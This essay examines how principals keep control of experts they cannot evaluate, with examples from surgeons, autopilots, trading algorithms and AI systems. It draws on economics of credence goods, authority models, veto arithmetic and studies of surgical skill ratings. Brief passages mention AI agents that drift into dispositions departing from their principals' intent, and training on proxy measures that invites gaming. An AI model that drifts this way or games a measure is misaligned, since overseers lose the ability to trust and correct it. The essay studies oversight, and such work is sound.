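# Keeping control of experts you cannot evaluate: lessons from surgeons, autopilots and trading algorithms

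## What control means when you cannot judge the work

Delegating to an expert means handing a task to a person or system that knows more about it than whoever hands it over. Patients delegate to surgeons, pilots to autopilots, and financial firms to trading algorithms, the programs that decide when to buy or sell and place the orders themselves. More and more people now delegate to AI systems. Somebody usually keeps the right to refuse the work, interrupt it or take it back, but often cannot tell good work from bad by looking at it. Economists call the party who hands over the task, and who should stay in charge of it, the principal. The expert is the party who does the task, whether human or machine. The competence gap is the difference in knowledge that stops the principal from judging the expert's work directly.

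The obstacle to judging the work differs in each case. A patient knows little about surgery and is unconscious during the operation, so she must use any control she has before the anaesthetic or after it. A pilot is awake, knows how to fly and can switch the autopilot off, but she may not clearly understand what it is doing or why. A trading firm's staff may have written the algorithm, and could probably tell whether a particular order made sense if they had an afternoon to study it, but the algorithm trades too fast for that.

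There are also several layers of principals. Passengers rely on a pilot and an autopilot and can inspect neither. Investors entrust money to a firm, which entrusts it to an algorithm. Regulators act for both groups and have legal powers that passengers and investors lack, but they usually know less detail than the airline or firm they supervise.

### Skill and motives

A principal may doubt whether an expert is able to do the job or whether the expert is trying to do it for her. These doubts call for different remedies. More training does not remove a surgeon's incentive to recommend operations when he is paid for each one. A flat salary does, but it won't make him more skilled. In practice, people rely on both an expert's ability and his intentions. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) describes a pilot whose duty is to check the aircraft's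 systems before relying on them. It notes that even a diligent pilot depends on the "expertise and good will" of engineers, inspectors and mechanics she will never meet.

Economists have mostly studied experts' motives. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) mentions in a footnote that experts may differ in their ability to diagnose or treat, but sets this aside as less specific to the markets it studies. That is reasonable for a theory of fraud, but the results don't address the risk to a patient whose surgeon is honest but unskilled.

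Unlike a human expert, an autopilot earns no fee and so has no motive to overcharge. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) argues that the economists' vocabulary of delegation carries over to AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out many-step tasks with little direct human involvement, but that the assumption of an expert with rival interests does not. The paper replaces that assumption with misalignment and drift, meaning that the system may have picked up dispositions that depart from what the principal laid down. The principal still faces much the same practical doubt, since a system that is capable of the task may be doing a slightly different one. The company that built the system, however, does have ordinary commercial interests.

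### Goods whose quality never shows

Most buyers get by without expertise because they can eventually judge the product themselves. In 1970, the economist Phillip Nelson classified goods by when buyers can do this. They can judge search goods, such as clothes, by inspecting them before purchase, and experience goods, such as wine, by using them afterwards (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011, *The Economics of Credence Goods*). *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, which are services whose quality or necessity the buyer cannot judge even after receiving them.

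Car repair is the standard illustration. A car stalls, the mechanic replaces the engine, and the car runs again. The customer can see that the problem is gone but not whether a small adjustment would have fixed it, so, as Dulleck and Kerschbamer point out, he cannot tell the right treatment from an excessive one. An old piece of advice is to ask the mechanic to put the replaced part in the trunk. This proves that the mechanic replaced something, but only a customer who can read a worn part can tell from it whether the replacement was necessary, and that customer had a smaller competence gap to begin with.

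*Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) classes doctors, lawyers, taxi drivers and financial advisors as sellers of credence goods, whose quality buyers often cannot judge even after the purchase. Markets for these goods produce fraud, and they also prevent customers from controlling sellers by learning from experience. A diner who gets a bad meal can go elsewhere, but a patient who recovers after an unnecessary operation may recommend the surgeon to friends because she does not know it was unnecessary.

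Autopilots and trading algorithms seem easier to judge, at least on ordinary days, because an aircraft visibly holds its altitude and a firm can check its profits every evening. Those records include few unusual situations, so for the user, the system's behavior in a situation that has not yet come up is still very close to a credence good, a product whose quality buyers cannot judge even after using it.

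### The right to decide and the power to decide

A principal who keeps the final say may still have little control over the decision. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions, and argue that real authority goes to whoever has the information. For example, shareholders have formal power over the board, but top executives may dominate it, and those executives in turn often approve whatever the divisions propose.

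In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal and an expert face several projects that look identical at the outset, and at least one is bad enough that picking blindly is worse than doing nothing. Both can spend effort on finding out what the projects are worth. If the principal finds out, she picks her own favourite, worth B to her. If only the expert finds out, he proposes *his* favourite, which is worth αB to her on average, where α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far their interests agree. She can refuse, but that would leave her with nothing, and choosing for herself might leave her with less. She therefore "optimally rubber-stamps" the proposal, in their phrase, because approving it is her best option and not because she is lazy.

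Write p for the chance that the principal becomes informed and q for the chance that the expert does. Her expected payoff is

pB + (1 − p)·q·αB − the cost of learning.

Each extra unit of p is therefore worth (1 − αq)B to her. If B = 100, α = 0.8 and q = 0.9, raising her chance of being informed by ten percentage points gains her 2.8. With a more capable and better-disposed expert, α and q both at 0.95, the same increase gains her about 1. The better the expert, the less she gains from understanding him, so her authority becomes a formality because things are going well.

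Overload and urgency speed this up. Aghion and Tirole give the example of outside members of a thesis jury who get involved only when the thesis is finished and by then have little choice but to accept it. Closer supervision has a drawback even when the principal has time for it, because in their model an expert who expects to be overruled puts less effort into finding good projects.

In a footnote, they add a qualification that matters a good deal for laypeople. An uninformed principal can sometimes make her approval conditional on evidence, refusing to sign until the expert shows her, in a form she can verify, that his proposal is not among the harmful ones. Although she still cannot pick the best project, she can use her formal authority to rule out the worst without any expertise of her own.

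### Control at a distance

Philosophers came to the same problem through the debate over autonomous weapons. Governments and campaigners widely agreed that such weapons should remain under "meaningful human control", but had not worked out what that required. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that having a human "in the loop" is not enough. Someone whose job is to press a button whenever a light comes on is in the loop and helps to cause the result, but has neither the information nor the options to steer it. They propose two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

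The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts those reasons concern. Baum and colleagues say a system tracks a reason if its behaviour would change if the reason changed. A good record does not show that a system meets this condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite an image classifier that accurately told wolves from huskies by looking for snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It would label a husky in the snow a wolf. A system can also track the relevant reasons in individual decisions but not across the whole task. A self-driving car may brake, merge and yield correctly all the way home and still rush a driver who wanted a safe trip more than a quick one.

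The tracing condition requires that a system's conduct be traceable to at least one person, among those who design or use it, who is in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold her responsible for it. The same person must meet both requirements. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a case in which everyone means well but nobody controls a weapon: the programmers know its limits exactly but think its use is the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overrate the weapon.

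Neither condition requires approval of each action, though participants in the weapons debate disagreed about whether such approval is necessary. Peter Asaro and others hold that an operator must decide on every attack shortly before it happens. Roorda holds that following proper targeting procedures before launch is sufficient. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control need not be close in time or space, but they doubt that a procedure alone gives a busy commander the understanding that tracing requires.

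On this account, a patient can have some control over an operation she sleeps through. Tracing is easy because the surgeon is a person who understands the work and answers for it. Tracking depends on whether the surgeon would operate differently on a patient with different priorities, such as a singer who would accept a higher risk of recurrence to protect her voice. A surgeon who would do so corresponds to a high α in Aghion and Tirole's terms, and a principal with a high α does well even if she approves everything put to her. But the patient can't learn whether α is high from her own signature, because she would have signed in any case.

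### When a veto helps

A principal who can approve, veto or stop an expert's work has real control only if she acts differently when the expert is wrong. Otherwise her control is nominal, because her use of that formal power does not depend on whether the expert is right. The catch rate, c, is the share of the expert's errors that she notices and stops. The false override rate, f, is the share of the expert's correct actions that she stops or changes. Control is nominal when c equals f. For someone who signs everything, both rates are zero. For a manager who sends back one proposal in ten, chosen more or less at random, to show that he is paying attention, both are 10%, although he may look like the more serious overseer.

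Nominal control can be worse than none because other people rely on it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025), the privacy watchdog for EU institutions, warns that adding human oversight to an automated system creates unfounded expectations among the organisations that deploy it and the people it affects. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes arrangements that make the overseer responsible for preventing harm without providing the means to do so.

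An organisation has to test its overseers to find out which kind of control it has, because paperwork will not show it. Langer, Lazar and Baum's *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* contrasts checklists, which are simple but possibly ineffective, with empirical testing, which is expensive. A checklist can confirm that a stop button exists, but measuring c and f requires giving the overseer known errors mixed with correct work and counting the results.

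Passing the test is still not enough to make a veto worth having. Let e be the expert's error rate, L the loss from an error that goes through, and K the loss from wrongly overriding a correct action. Assume that stopping an error avoids its whole cost. A veto then improves matters only if

e·c·L > (1 − e)·f·K + the cost of checking.

The left side is the harm the principal prevents per decision. The right side is the harm she causes, plus her time. Suppose the expert errs 1% of the time, the false override rate is 5%, L = 10, K = 1, and checking takes no time. With a catch rate of 30%, the principal prevents 0.01 × 0.30 × 10 = 0.030 and causes 0.99 × 0.05 × 1 = 0.0495. Her control is real, since she is six times as likely to stop a wrong action as a right one, but everybody would be better off if she left the expert alone. With a catch rate of 80%, she prevents 0.080, so the veto helps.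 The break-even point is just under 50%. To see whether people reach it, we can look at the catch rates psychologists have measured among people who watch automation.

Now let the expert improve and keep everything else fixed:

| Expert's error rate | Harm from wrong overrides, per decision | Catch rate needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0475 | 9.5% |
| 1% | 0.0495 | 49.5% |
| 0.5% | 0.0498 | 99.5% |
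| 0.1% | 0.0500 | impossible |

As an expert improves, the principal has fewer errors to catch and slightly more correct actions to spoil. At an error rate of 0.1%, even a principal who caught every error would do net harm unless she also interfered with good work much less often.

The engineering psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) described an irony of automation that *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates. Companies install automation because it does the job more reliably or cheaply than the operator, and then ask the operator to make sure it is working. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) finds the same arrangement in parts of AI-based medical diagnosis, but also points to cases in which human operators caught the machine's errors.

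*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) models a person who either accepts an AI system's answer or works the problem out alone, which takes effort. A rational person may accept the answer even when she is more likely than the system to be right, because the gain in accuracy is too small to justify the effort.

These results don't justify abolishing vetoes in general. The table holds L at 10, but some experts' rare errors are catastrophic. If L is 1,000 and the error rate is 0.1%, even the principal who catches only 30% of errors prevents a loss of 0.30 per decision and causes a loss of 0.05. The calculation also treats e as fixed, but an expert who knows that someone is watching may take more care or, as in Aghion and Tirole's model, show less initiative.

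A weak overseer can also do better by intervening less. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat oversight as signal detection: the overseer gets a noisy impression of how wrong something looks and intervenes when that impression is strong enough. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses the same theory to distinguish people's ability to tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice from their willingness to follow advice at all. An overseer can catch more errors by vetoing more, but she will also override more correct actions. Under the theory's standard assumptions, the overseer who catches 30% of errors (c) and overrides 5% of correct actions (f) would do best to act only on her strongest suspicions, stopping about 7% of errors and under 0.5% of correct actions. She would then prevent harm of about 0.0069 per decision and cause harm of 0.0045, a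 very modest net benefit, whereas her old threshold did more harm than good.

To do much better than that, the singer needs to know something the expert does not. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) examines cases where a human and an AI system draw on the same information. People tend to count the shared evidence twice, like a physician who adjusts an AI recommendation for a test result it already includes. When the overlap is large, the best choice is either the human alone or the AI alone, never the human with AI assistance. A layperson who rereads the expert's evidence with less training is unlikely to improve on the expert's judgment. But the singer may be the only person in the room who knows how much her voice matters to her, even though she cannot judge where the surgeon should cut.

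## Choosing a surgeon by credentials, peers and results

The singer may know better than any surgeon what her voice is worth to her, but she still has to choose a surgeon, using evidence that a person without surgical training can use. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists five kinds: the arguments rival experts give, agreement from other experts, appraisals by people who judge experts (including the credentials they award), evidence of interests and biases, and track records.

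The philosopher Goldman mostly asked whom to believe when two experts disagree, and he set aside people whose expertise is a skill, such as violinists. A surgeon needs both kinds of expertise, first to advise on whether to operate and then to perform the operation, and may be much better at one than the other.

### Five kinds of evidence

When one surgeon recommends an operation and another advises against it, the patient cannot check whether much of what they say is true. Goldman calls such claims esoteric. But if one surgeon answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, the first probably knows more. Goldman thinks this is legitimate evidence but delicate to use, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses also sound well informed. Surgeons also become fluent by repeating the same consultation, whatever their complication rates.

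She could instead count how many doctors speak well of him. Goldman shows with a little probability theory why the count can mislead. Let H be the hypothesis that the surgeon is good, and let X and Y be recommendations from two doctors. The two recommendations together multiply the odds of H by

[P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)]

Say the first doctor would recommend a good surgeon 80% of the time and a mediocre one 40% of the time. Her recommendation then doubles the odds that the surgeon is good. A recommendation from an equally discerning second doctor doubles them again if he has formed his own view. But if he only passes on what she told him, he is as likely to do so when she is wrong as when she is right, so his recommendation leaves the odds unchanged. Ten local doctors may all praise a surgeon because one of them once did. The opinion of an anaesthetist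 who has watched the surgeon operate is then more useful than those of the other nine, since she would have had a chance to notice if the first doctor was wrong.

Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, because established experts certify a trainee who has mastered what they consider fundamental. A certificate is valuable evidence that a surgeon once met a standard, but patients can't use it to rank surgeons who have all met that standard. It also doesn't guarantee good conduct later. Ian Paterson was a fully qualified English breast surgeon when he harmed patients with needless operations, for which a court jailed him in 2017.

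An expert's interests are easier for a layperson to learn about. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. If only one of two experts has a reason to distort the truth, the novice should trust the other. But often both do, and a profession-wide bias is very hard for an outsider to see because everyone she might ask shares it.

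That leaves track records, which Goldman thinks may be the novice's best evidence. He argues that a person who can't judge an expert's current answers may still be able to judge his past ones, because a question can be esoteric at one time and easy at another. Few people in 2001 could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing there on the day will know. In the same way, a patient who can't tell beforehand whether a treatment will work may be able to tell afterwards that it did.

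Goldman's examples are feats that nobody manages by luck, such as landing a spacecraft on the moon. A successful operation is much weaker evidence of skill, because most patients of mediocre surgeons also recover. It also doesn't show that the patient needed the operation, which is the credence-good problem again. And Goldman concedes that novices can only occasionally obtain an expert's track record. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later reply to Goldman and his successors, doubts that novices who try to decide between experts will reliably end up with better justified judgements, and recommends giving up the attempt.

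Goldman suggests that when track records are scarce, novices can use them to identify a few experts and then rely on those experts' opinions of others. For surgery, this depends on whether surgeons can tell good surgeons from bad ones, which researchers have tested.

### Surgeons rating surgeons

In *Surgical skill and complication rates after bariatric surgery*, Birkmeyer, Finks and colleagues (2013) asked 20 surgeons in Michigan to each submit one video of themselves performing a laparoscopic gastric bypass, a keyhole operation for obesity. At least ten other surgeons rated each video from 1 to 5 without knowing who was operating. Average ratings ranged from 2.6 to 4.8. The researchers then compared the ratings with risk-adjusted results for 10,343 patients in an externally audited registry.

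| Outcome | Bottom quartile of rated skill | Top quartile |
|---|---|---|
| Complications | 14.5% | 5.2% |
| Reoperation | 3.4% | 1.6% |
| Readmission | 6.3% | 2.7% |
| Death | 0.26% | 0.05% |
| Length of operation | 137 minutes | 98 minutes |

These differences are large, especially since the surgeons chose their own videos and presumably left out their worst. If skill explains the whole difference, about one in eleven patients of bottom-quartile surgeons would avoid a complication by switching to a top-quartile surgeon. The study can't establish that, because each quartile had only five surgeons and the better-rated ones may also have had better teams or more practice.

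Dlouhy, Rao and colleagues (2014) objected in a letter responding to the study, *Surgical Skill and Complication Rates after Bariatric Surgery*, that gastric bypass is a fairly standard procedure and that the finding might not carry over to other operations. Later results partly support this objection. Varban, Thumma and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Effect of Surgical Skill on Outcomes for Laparoscopic Sleeve Gastrectomy*, repeated the study with 25 surgeons and a technically easier obesity operation. Skill ratings varied about as widely as before but did not correlate with overall complication rates. Patients of the top-rated surgeons did have fewer reoperations (0.24% against 0.92%) and fewer haemorrhages (0.85% against 1.27%). Serious complications were so rare for all the surgeons that greater skill could not have reduced them much.

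Ratings of technique also seem to be a poor guide to whether the operation achieves its purpose. Scally, Varban and colleagues (2016) found in *Video Ratings of Surgical Skill and Late Outcomes of Bariatric Surgery* that patients of highly rated bypass surgeons had lost no more weight after a year than patients of poorly rated ones.

Evidence from Illinois is more favourable. Seventeen surgeons there submitted videos of an operation to remove part of the colon, and raters scored their skill. The lowest-rated group had a complication rate of 20.6% after colon surgery, against 15.5% for the highest-rated, and ratings accounted for about 26% of the variation in complication rates between surgeons. The ratings also predicted complications after the surgeons' other operations, so they apparently reflected more than familiarity with one procedure. They did not predict complications that have little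 to do with technique, as one would expect if they measured skill and not just which surgeons had healthier patients.

However, the four lowest-rated Illinois surgeons had performed only 26 of the 1,120 colon operations in the data, so their 20.6% rate depends heavily on a statistical model that estimates rates for surgeons with few cases. The evidence is worse for the most demanding procedures. *Manual Video-Based Skill Assessment Does Not Predict Postoperative Outcomes* (Favazza, Rubinov and colleagues, 2026) reports a negative result for complex robotic surgery on the upper gut, liver and pancreas.

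So peers can see differences in technique, at least for some operations. Those differences matter most where complications depend mainly on technique and are common enough to count.

### Could patients or software do the rating?

Surgeons' time is expensive, so researchers have tried using crowds of laypeople to assess surgical skill instead. *Laypersons versus experienced surgeons in assessing simulated robot-assisted radical prostatectomy* (Olsen, Konge and colleagues, 2023) came very close to testing a patient's own choice of surgeon. The researchers explained the rating scale and the anatomy to 149 members of a Danish panel of volunteer patients, then showed each of them ten five-minute clips of prostate removal on a simulator. Some of the surgeons in the clips were specialists in the operation, and others were trainees who had never performed robotic surgery on a patient. After each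 clip, the volunteers said whether they would trust this doctor to operate on them.

The volunteers said yes in 248 of 503 ratings of novices and 258 of 493 ratings of specialists. If we count a novice as an error to catch, their catch rate, in the previous section's terms, was 51% and their false override rate was 48%. A veto used like that is a veto almost in name only, even though all the volunteers were paying attention and trying to choose well. Those with some healthcare education came slightly less close to the experts' scores than the rest. The two experienced surgeons who rated the same clips could tell novices from specialists, but not novices from the group in between.

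Ketel, Klarenbeek and colleagues (2023), in *Crowd-sourced and expert video assessment in minimally invasive esophagectomy*, found much the same with real operations to remove the oesophagus. Paid crowd workers rated 64 clips in under two days, with at least 30 people rating each clip, while the experts took three and a half months to rate their share. Both groups gave an average score of 14.34 on a scale from 4 to 20. But the crowd scored every clip near the average, between 12.8 and 15.6, while the experts' scores ranged from 7.5 to 19.5, and the two groups agreed poorly about which clips were better. The experts' scores on this general-purpose scale did not track the surgical team's experience either, though.

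Other studies give more support to crowd ratings. *Crowdsourcing in health and medical research*, a 2020 review, found that crowds rated surgical skill effectively compared with experts in 16 of 17 studies, but it graded the evidence for that agreement as low quality. In *Measuring to Improve*, a 2016 Michigan study, both peers and screened laypeople rated 76 clips of prostate surgery by 12 practising surgeons. *Technical Skill Assessment of Surgeons Performing Robot-Assisted Radical Prostatectomy*, a 2017 UroToday conference report, describes the correlation between the two groups' ratings as strong. It also covers a follow-up in which 285 crowd workers rated 29 surgeons within four hours. Patients of the surgeons whom the crowd ranked in the top quarter had fewer readmissions and catheter replacements than patients of those in the bottom quarter, but no less excess blood loss.

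The findings probably conflict partly because the tasks differed. Olsen and colleagues point out that many of the earlier studies used basic exercises, such as moving pegs, and compared beginners with experts, whom anybody could tell apart. The Michigan follow-up used clips of one stitching step, joining the bladder to the urethra, where clumsiness may be easier to see. It also averaged about 30 ratings per surgeon. A patient has only her own opinion unless somebody collects the videos and organises a crowd to rate them.

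AI raters are faster still. Cheng, Abdul-Muhsin and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Cross-Rubric Surgical Skill Assessment via Joint Embedding Prediction*, trained a model on experts' ratings of medical students practising stitches. On 46 videos held out from training, its scores correlated with the experts' at about 0.91, and it sorted the students into novice, intermediate and proficient with 85% accuracy. It did worst on the intermediate students, which matters for choosing a surgeon because practising surgeons probably differ less than novice and proficient students do.

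Dang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) also report good agreement with experts in *SurgSkill-Bench*, which uses 214 one-minute training clips. They divided the clips at random and lacked full records of who appeared in which, so they can't show that their models would work on trainees whose clips weren't used to build them. They also warn that their cutoff between high and low scores is just the dataset's median, not a clinical standard of competence.

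General-purpose models did badly in *How to "train" a surgeon?* (2026). Several seemed accurate at checking whether surgeons had met safety criteria because they usually gave the most common answer, but their agreement with human raters was close to what chance would produce. Some tended to credit surgeons with steps that the human raters had marked as poorly done. The test included models as old as GPT-4o-mini, so it is weak evidence about the best systems of late 2026.

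The larger gap is between scoring practice stitches and scoring operations on real patients. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastrointestinal Surgery*, a 2025 review, found 37 studies of AI for skill assessment and training, of which only about five used real operations and three tested their systems at outside or multiple centres. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* adds that using such scores for certification requires evidence that they don't depend on the camera angle, the equipment or the patient's build. Where peer ratings don't predict what happens to patients, a system that learns to copy those ratings won't either, even if it copies them perfectly.

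One way round the ceiling is to train AI on patients' outcomes. Healthcare in Europe describes a 2026 system called Frame-to-Outcome, which breaks down a surgeon's movements during the nerve-sparing part of prostate surgery and uses them to predict how the patient will recover. HospiMedica's *AI Analyzes Surgical Movements to Improve Prostatectomy Outcomes* reports that the system performed in line with expert reviewers and took far less time. If such predictions hold up in other hospitals, patients could eventually learn more from a surgeon's videos than from the surgeon's results, because results accumulate very slowly.

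### How many operations it takes to tell

We can use the Michigan figures to calculate how slowly results reveal a surgeon's skill. If a friend has a bypass and recovers without complications, as 94.8% of top-quartile surgeons' patients and 85.5% of bottom-quartile surgeons' patients do, her recovery multiplies the odds that her surgeon is in the top quartile rather than the bottom by 0.948/0.855, or about 1.11. A complication divides those odds by 0.145/0.052, or 2.8. It therefore takes ten uneventful recoveries to offset one complication, and few patients have eleven friends who used the same surgeon.

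Now suppose a hospital wants to test whether a surgeon's complication rate is worse than the top-quartile rate. It accepts a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a surgeon who is at that rate, and wants an 80% chance of flagging one who is really at the bottom-quartile rate. Write p₀ for the top-quartile rate and p₁ for the bottom-quartile rate. The standard approximation for the number of operations is

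n = [(1.645·√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842·√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

The approximation is a bit optimistic when events are rare, so the table also gives exact results. The exact rule for complications is to flag any surgeon with seven or more in 62 operations, and the rule for deaths is to flag any surgeon with three or more in about 1,650, which carries a 5.1% risk of a false alarm. The last row assumes 94 operations a year, the average for the bottom-rated surgeons in Varban and colleagues' study.

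| | Using complications | Using deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Top-quartile rate, p₀ | 5.2% | 0.05% |
| Bottom-quartile rate, p₁ | 14.5% | 0.26% |
| Operations needed, approximate formula | 51 | 1,438 |
| Operations needed, exact count | 62 | about 1,650 |
| Time at 94 operations a year | 8 months | 17½ years |

A surgeon could be near retirement before the deaths gave him away.

Even these numbers are optimistic, because they assume that the hospital knows the top-quartile rate exactly, that risk adjustment has made the patients comparable, and that one complication doesn't make another more likely. They also assume that the hospital chose this surgeon before looking at the results. If it runs the complication test on 100 surgeons who are all at the top-quartile rate, it will still flag about four of them by chance. The Michigan gap is also wide, and telling an average surgeon from a slightly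 worse one takes far more cases.

Walker, Neuburger and colleagues (2013), in *Public reporting of surgeon outcomes*, calculated how many operations it takes to detect a surgeon whose death rate is well above the national one, for several kinds of surgery in England. The calculation above instead compares the two ends of a small group, but the lesson is the same. Many surgeons do too few operations for death rates to pick out the poor performers, and the public may then take the lack of a warning as a sign of safety. With the Michigan figures, a surgeon at the bottom-quartile death rate who does 94 bypasses in a year has a 78% chance of losing no patients, compared with 95% for a top-quartile surgeon. A patient therefore learns almost nothing from reading "no deaths last year", though she will probably feel reassured.

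Hospitals can get larger samples by combining several years or several surgeons. Combining years means judging a surgeon partly on old work, while a figure for a whole department can hide one bad surgeon among five good ones. Hospitals can judge a surgeon sooner by complications than by deaths, but only if they record complications honestly and all define them the same way, which is why the external audit in Michigan matters.

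### What surgeons do when their results are public

New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates after heart bypass surgery in the early 1990s. These report cards were meant to help patients choose and to push surgeons to improve, but they also gave surgeons a reason to avoid patients who were more likely to die.

Risk adjustment is meant to remove surgeons' reason to avoid high-risk patients, but a surgeon who has examined a patient has information that the statistical formula lacks. Suppose the formula puts a frail woman's risk of dying at 10% and the surgeon thinks it is 20%. If he is right, operating adds 0.2 expected deaths to his record, but the adjustment accounts for only 0.1. He can protect his figures by declining to operate, because they don't include patients he turns away. AI developers face a related problem when they train a system to do well on a measure that only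 partly captures what they want.

Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, looked for this behaviour by comparing elderly heart patients in New York and Pennsylvania with similar patients in other states, before and after report cards were published. They included heart-attack patients who never had surgery, which matters because surgeons' own records leave out the people they turn away. After the report cards appeared, bypass surgery in the two states shifted towards healthier patients. Sicker patients had worse outcomes and cost more to treat. Sick patients also became more likely to end up at hospitals suited to them, but Dranove and colleagues judged that the harm outweighed this benefit, at least in the short run.

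Peterson, DeLong and colleagues (1998) had taken a more favourable view of New York. They found that elderly New Yorkers became more likely to have a bypass after a heart attack, that they did not start leaving the state for the surgery, and that deaths after bypass fell faster than in the country as a whole. These results don't rule out what Dranove and colleagues found, because surgeons can do more operations in total while shifting them towards healthier people, and the death rate after surgery would be expected to fall with or without that shift. But they do count against the idea that surgeons simply refused to operate on old people.

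Stronger evidence that publishing results doesn't always lead surgeons to avoid sick patients comes from England, which began publishing them for named consultants in ten specialties in 2013. Vallance, Fearnhead and colleagues (2018) studied bowel cancer surgery before and after the change. They found no fall in the share of patients who had surgery and no shift towards lower-risk patients, and deaths went down. This may be partly because English hospitals normally discuss cancer patients in a team meeting, where a surgeon who wanted to turn down a risky case would have to explain why to colleagues.

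New York publishes reports on individual heart surgeons and England does the same for consultants, but many patients elsewhere have nothing comparable to look up. Hospitals can instead share results and videos among themselves, as the Michigan and Illinois programmes did to improve care. Surgeons have less reason to avoid sick patients when their results aren't public, but patients then have to trust the programme to act when a surgeon keeps getting low ratings.

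### What a patient can find out alone

A patient can check a surgeon's credentials in a few minutes, which will rule out people with no training. She can ask whoever recommended him whether they have seen his work or have only heard good things about it. She can also ask how he is paid and how many times he performs the operation each year. In Varban and colleagues' study, the top-rated surgeons did 224 sleeve gastrectomies a year and the bottom-rated did 73. Practice may make surgeons better, and good surgeons may attract more patients, but a surgeon who operates on people who don't need it will also have a high number.

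She can learn very little from his manner or one friend's recovery, and Olsen and colleagues' evidence suggests she may learn nothing from a video of him at work. Blind ratings by peers and audited complication rates are the best evidence for telling good surgeons from poor ones, but she can't produce either. It takes an institution to get ten surgeons to watch the same video, or to count complications in 62 comparable patients when each patient sees only her own outcome. A hospital can also act on what it finds by retraining a surgeon or stopping him from operating, which protects patients who never thought to ask. She can still ask whether the hospital sends its results to an audited registry, and who has the power to act if her surgeon's results are poor.

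## Payment, liability and the expert's motives

A surgeon with excellent results may still recommend an operation because he earns more by operating. Several studies suggest that experts respond to such incentives. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter cite Swiss figures showing that the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family. In the United States, according to Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, doctors who weren't radiologists ordered many more MRI scans once they had bought scanners and could bill for the scans. Physicians' families may simply be healthier, and some of the extra scans may have been useful, so we can't tell from either finding how much treatment was unnecessary. To measure unnecessary treatment, economists have recreated the situation in the laboratory, where they know what every customer needs.

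### Three ways to cheat a customer

An expert who diagnoses a problem and sells the solution has three ways to profit from the competence gap. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer illustrate them with a broken cooler in a car. A mechanic overtreats if he replaces the cooler when a new gasket would be enough. He undertreats if he replaces only the gasket when the car needs a new cooler, and the cooler leaks again a few days later. He overcharges if he replaces the gasket and bills for a cooler.

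The customer will notice undertreatment when the car breaks down again, but he may never notice overtreatment or overcharging. Overtreatment wastes a cooler, while overcharging only moves money from him to the mechanic, at least until customers start putting off repairs for fear of being overcharged.

### Equal profit margins

Take a garage where half the customers' cars have a minor fault and half have a major one. A cheap repair costs the garage 2 and fixes only minor faults. A thorough repair costs 6 and fixes both kinds. A working car is worth 10 to its owner. If the owner can see which repair he got, the garage's temptation depends on its prices:

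| Price of cheap / thorough repair | Profit on cheap repair | Profit on thorough repair | Temptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 / 8 | 4 | 2 | Undertreat |
| 4 / 10 | 2 | 4 | Overtreat |
| 6 / 10 | 4 | 4 | None |

At prices of 6 and 10, the garage earns 4 whichever repair it does, so it has no financial reason to recommend the wrong one. The owner doesn't have to understand cars for this to work, but he has to see which repair he got. Otherwise the garage can do the cheap repair, charge 10 and make 8. He also needs to know that the margins are equal. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe a model by Hilger in which the market cannot keep every expert honest if customers don't know the experts' costs.

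Another arrangement is easier for the owner, who only has to check that the car works. Suppose the garage has to fix the car and charges 8 for any repair. On a minor fault, it earns 6 from the cheap repair and 2 from the thorough one, so it chooses the cheap one. On a major fault, it has to do the thorough repair and earns 2.

Economists use "liability" for the seller's obligation to solve the customer's problem and "verifiability" for the customer's ability to check which treatment he received. In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's 2006 theory, either is enough to make honest treatment the seller's best choice. The theory assumes, among other things, that the customer commits to the seller before the diagnosis. A real car owner can leave after hearing the diagnosis, and if he is told he needs the repair priced at 10 and the car is worth 10 to him, he gains nothing by staying.

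### Testing the theory on students

Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter tested this with 936 students and the same costs as in the example. Groups of four sellers and four customers played 16 rounds. Sellers posted their prices, and customers decided whether to buy before anyone told them what they needed. Anyone who didn't trade received 1.6.

The researchers varied liability, verifiability, reputation and competition in every combination, which made 16 versions of the game. Reputation meant that customers could recognise a seller and look up their own past dealings with him. Competition meant that they could choose among the four sellers. These are the results without reputation or competition:

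| Protection | Customers who traded | Undertreatment of major problems | Overcharging | Share of possible gains achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 53% | 88% | 18% |
| Verifiability | 50% | 60% | Impossible | 16% |
| Liability | 82% | Impossible | 75% | 84% |
| Both | 82% | Impossible | Impossible | 81% |

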